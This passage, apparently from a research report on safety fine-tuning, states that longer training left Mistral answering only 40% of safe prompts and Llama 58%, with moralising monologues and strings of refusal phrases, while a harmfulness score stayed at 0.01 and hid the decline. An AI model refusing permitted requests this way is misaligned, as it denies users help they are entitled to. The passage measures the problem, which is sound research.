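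Longer training made the problem worse. After 400 updates, Mistral answered only 40% of safe prompts, and after 1,000 updates Llama answered 58%. Many of their answers to harmful requests had become moralising monologues or strings of refusal phrases. The harmfulness score stayed at 0.01 throughout, so a developer watching only that score would have had no reason to stop.
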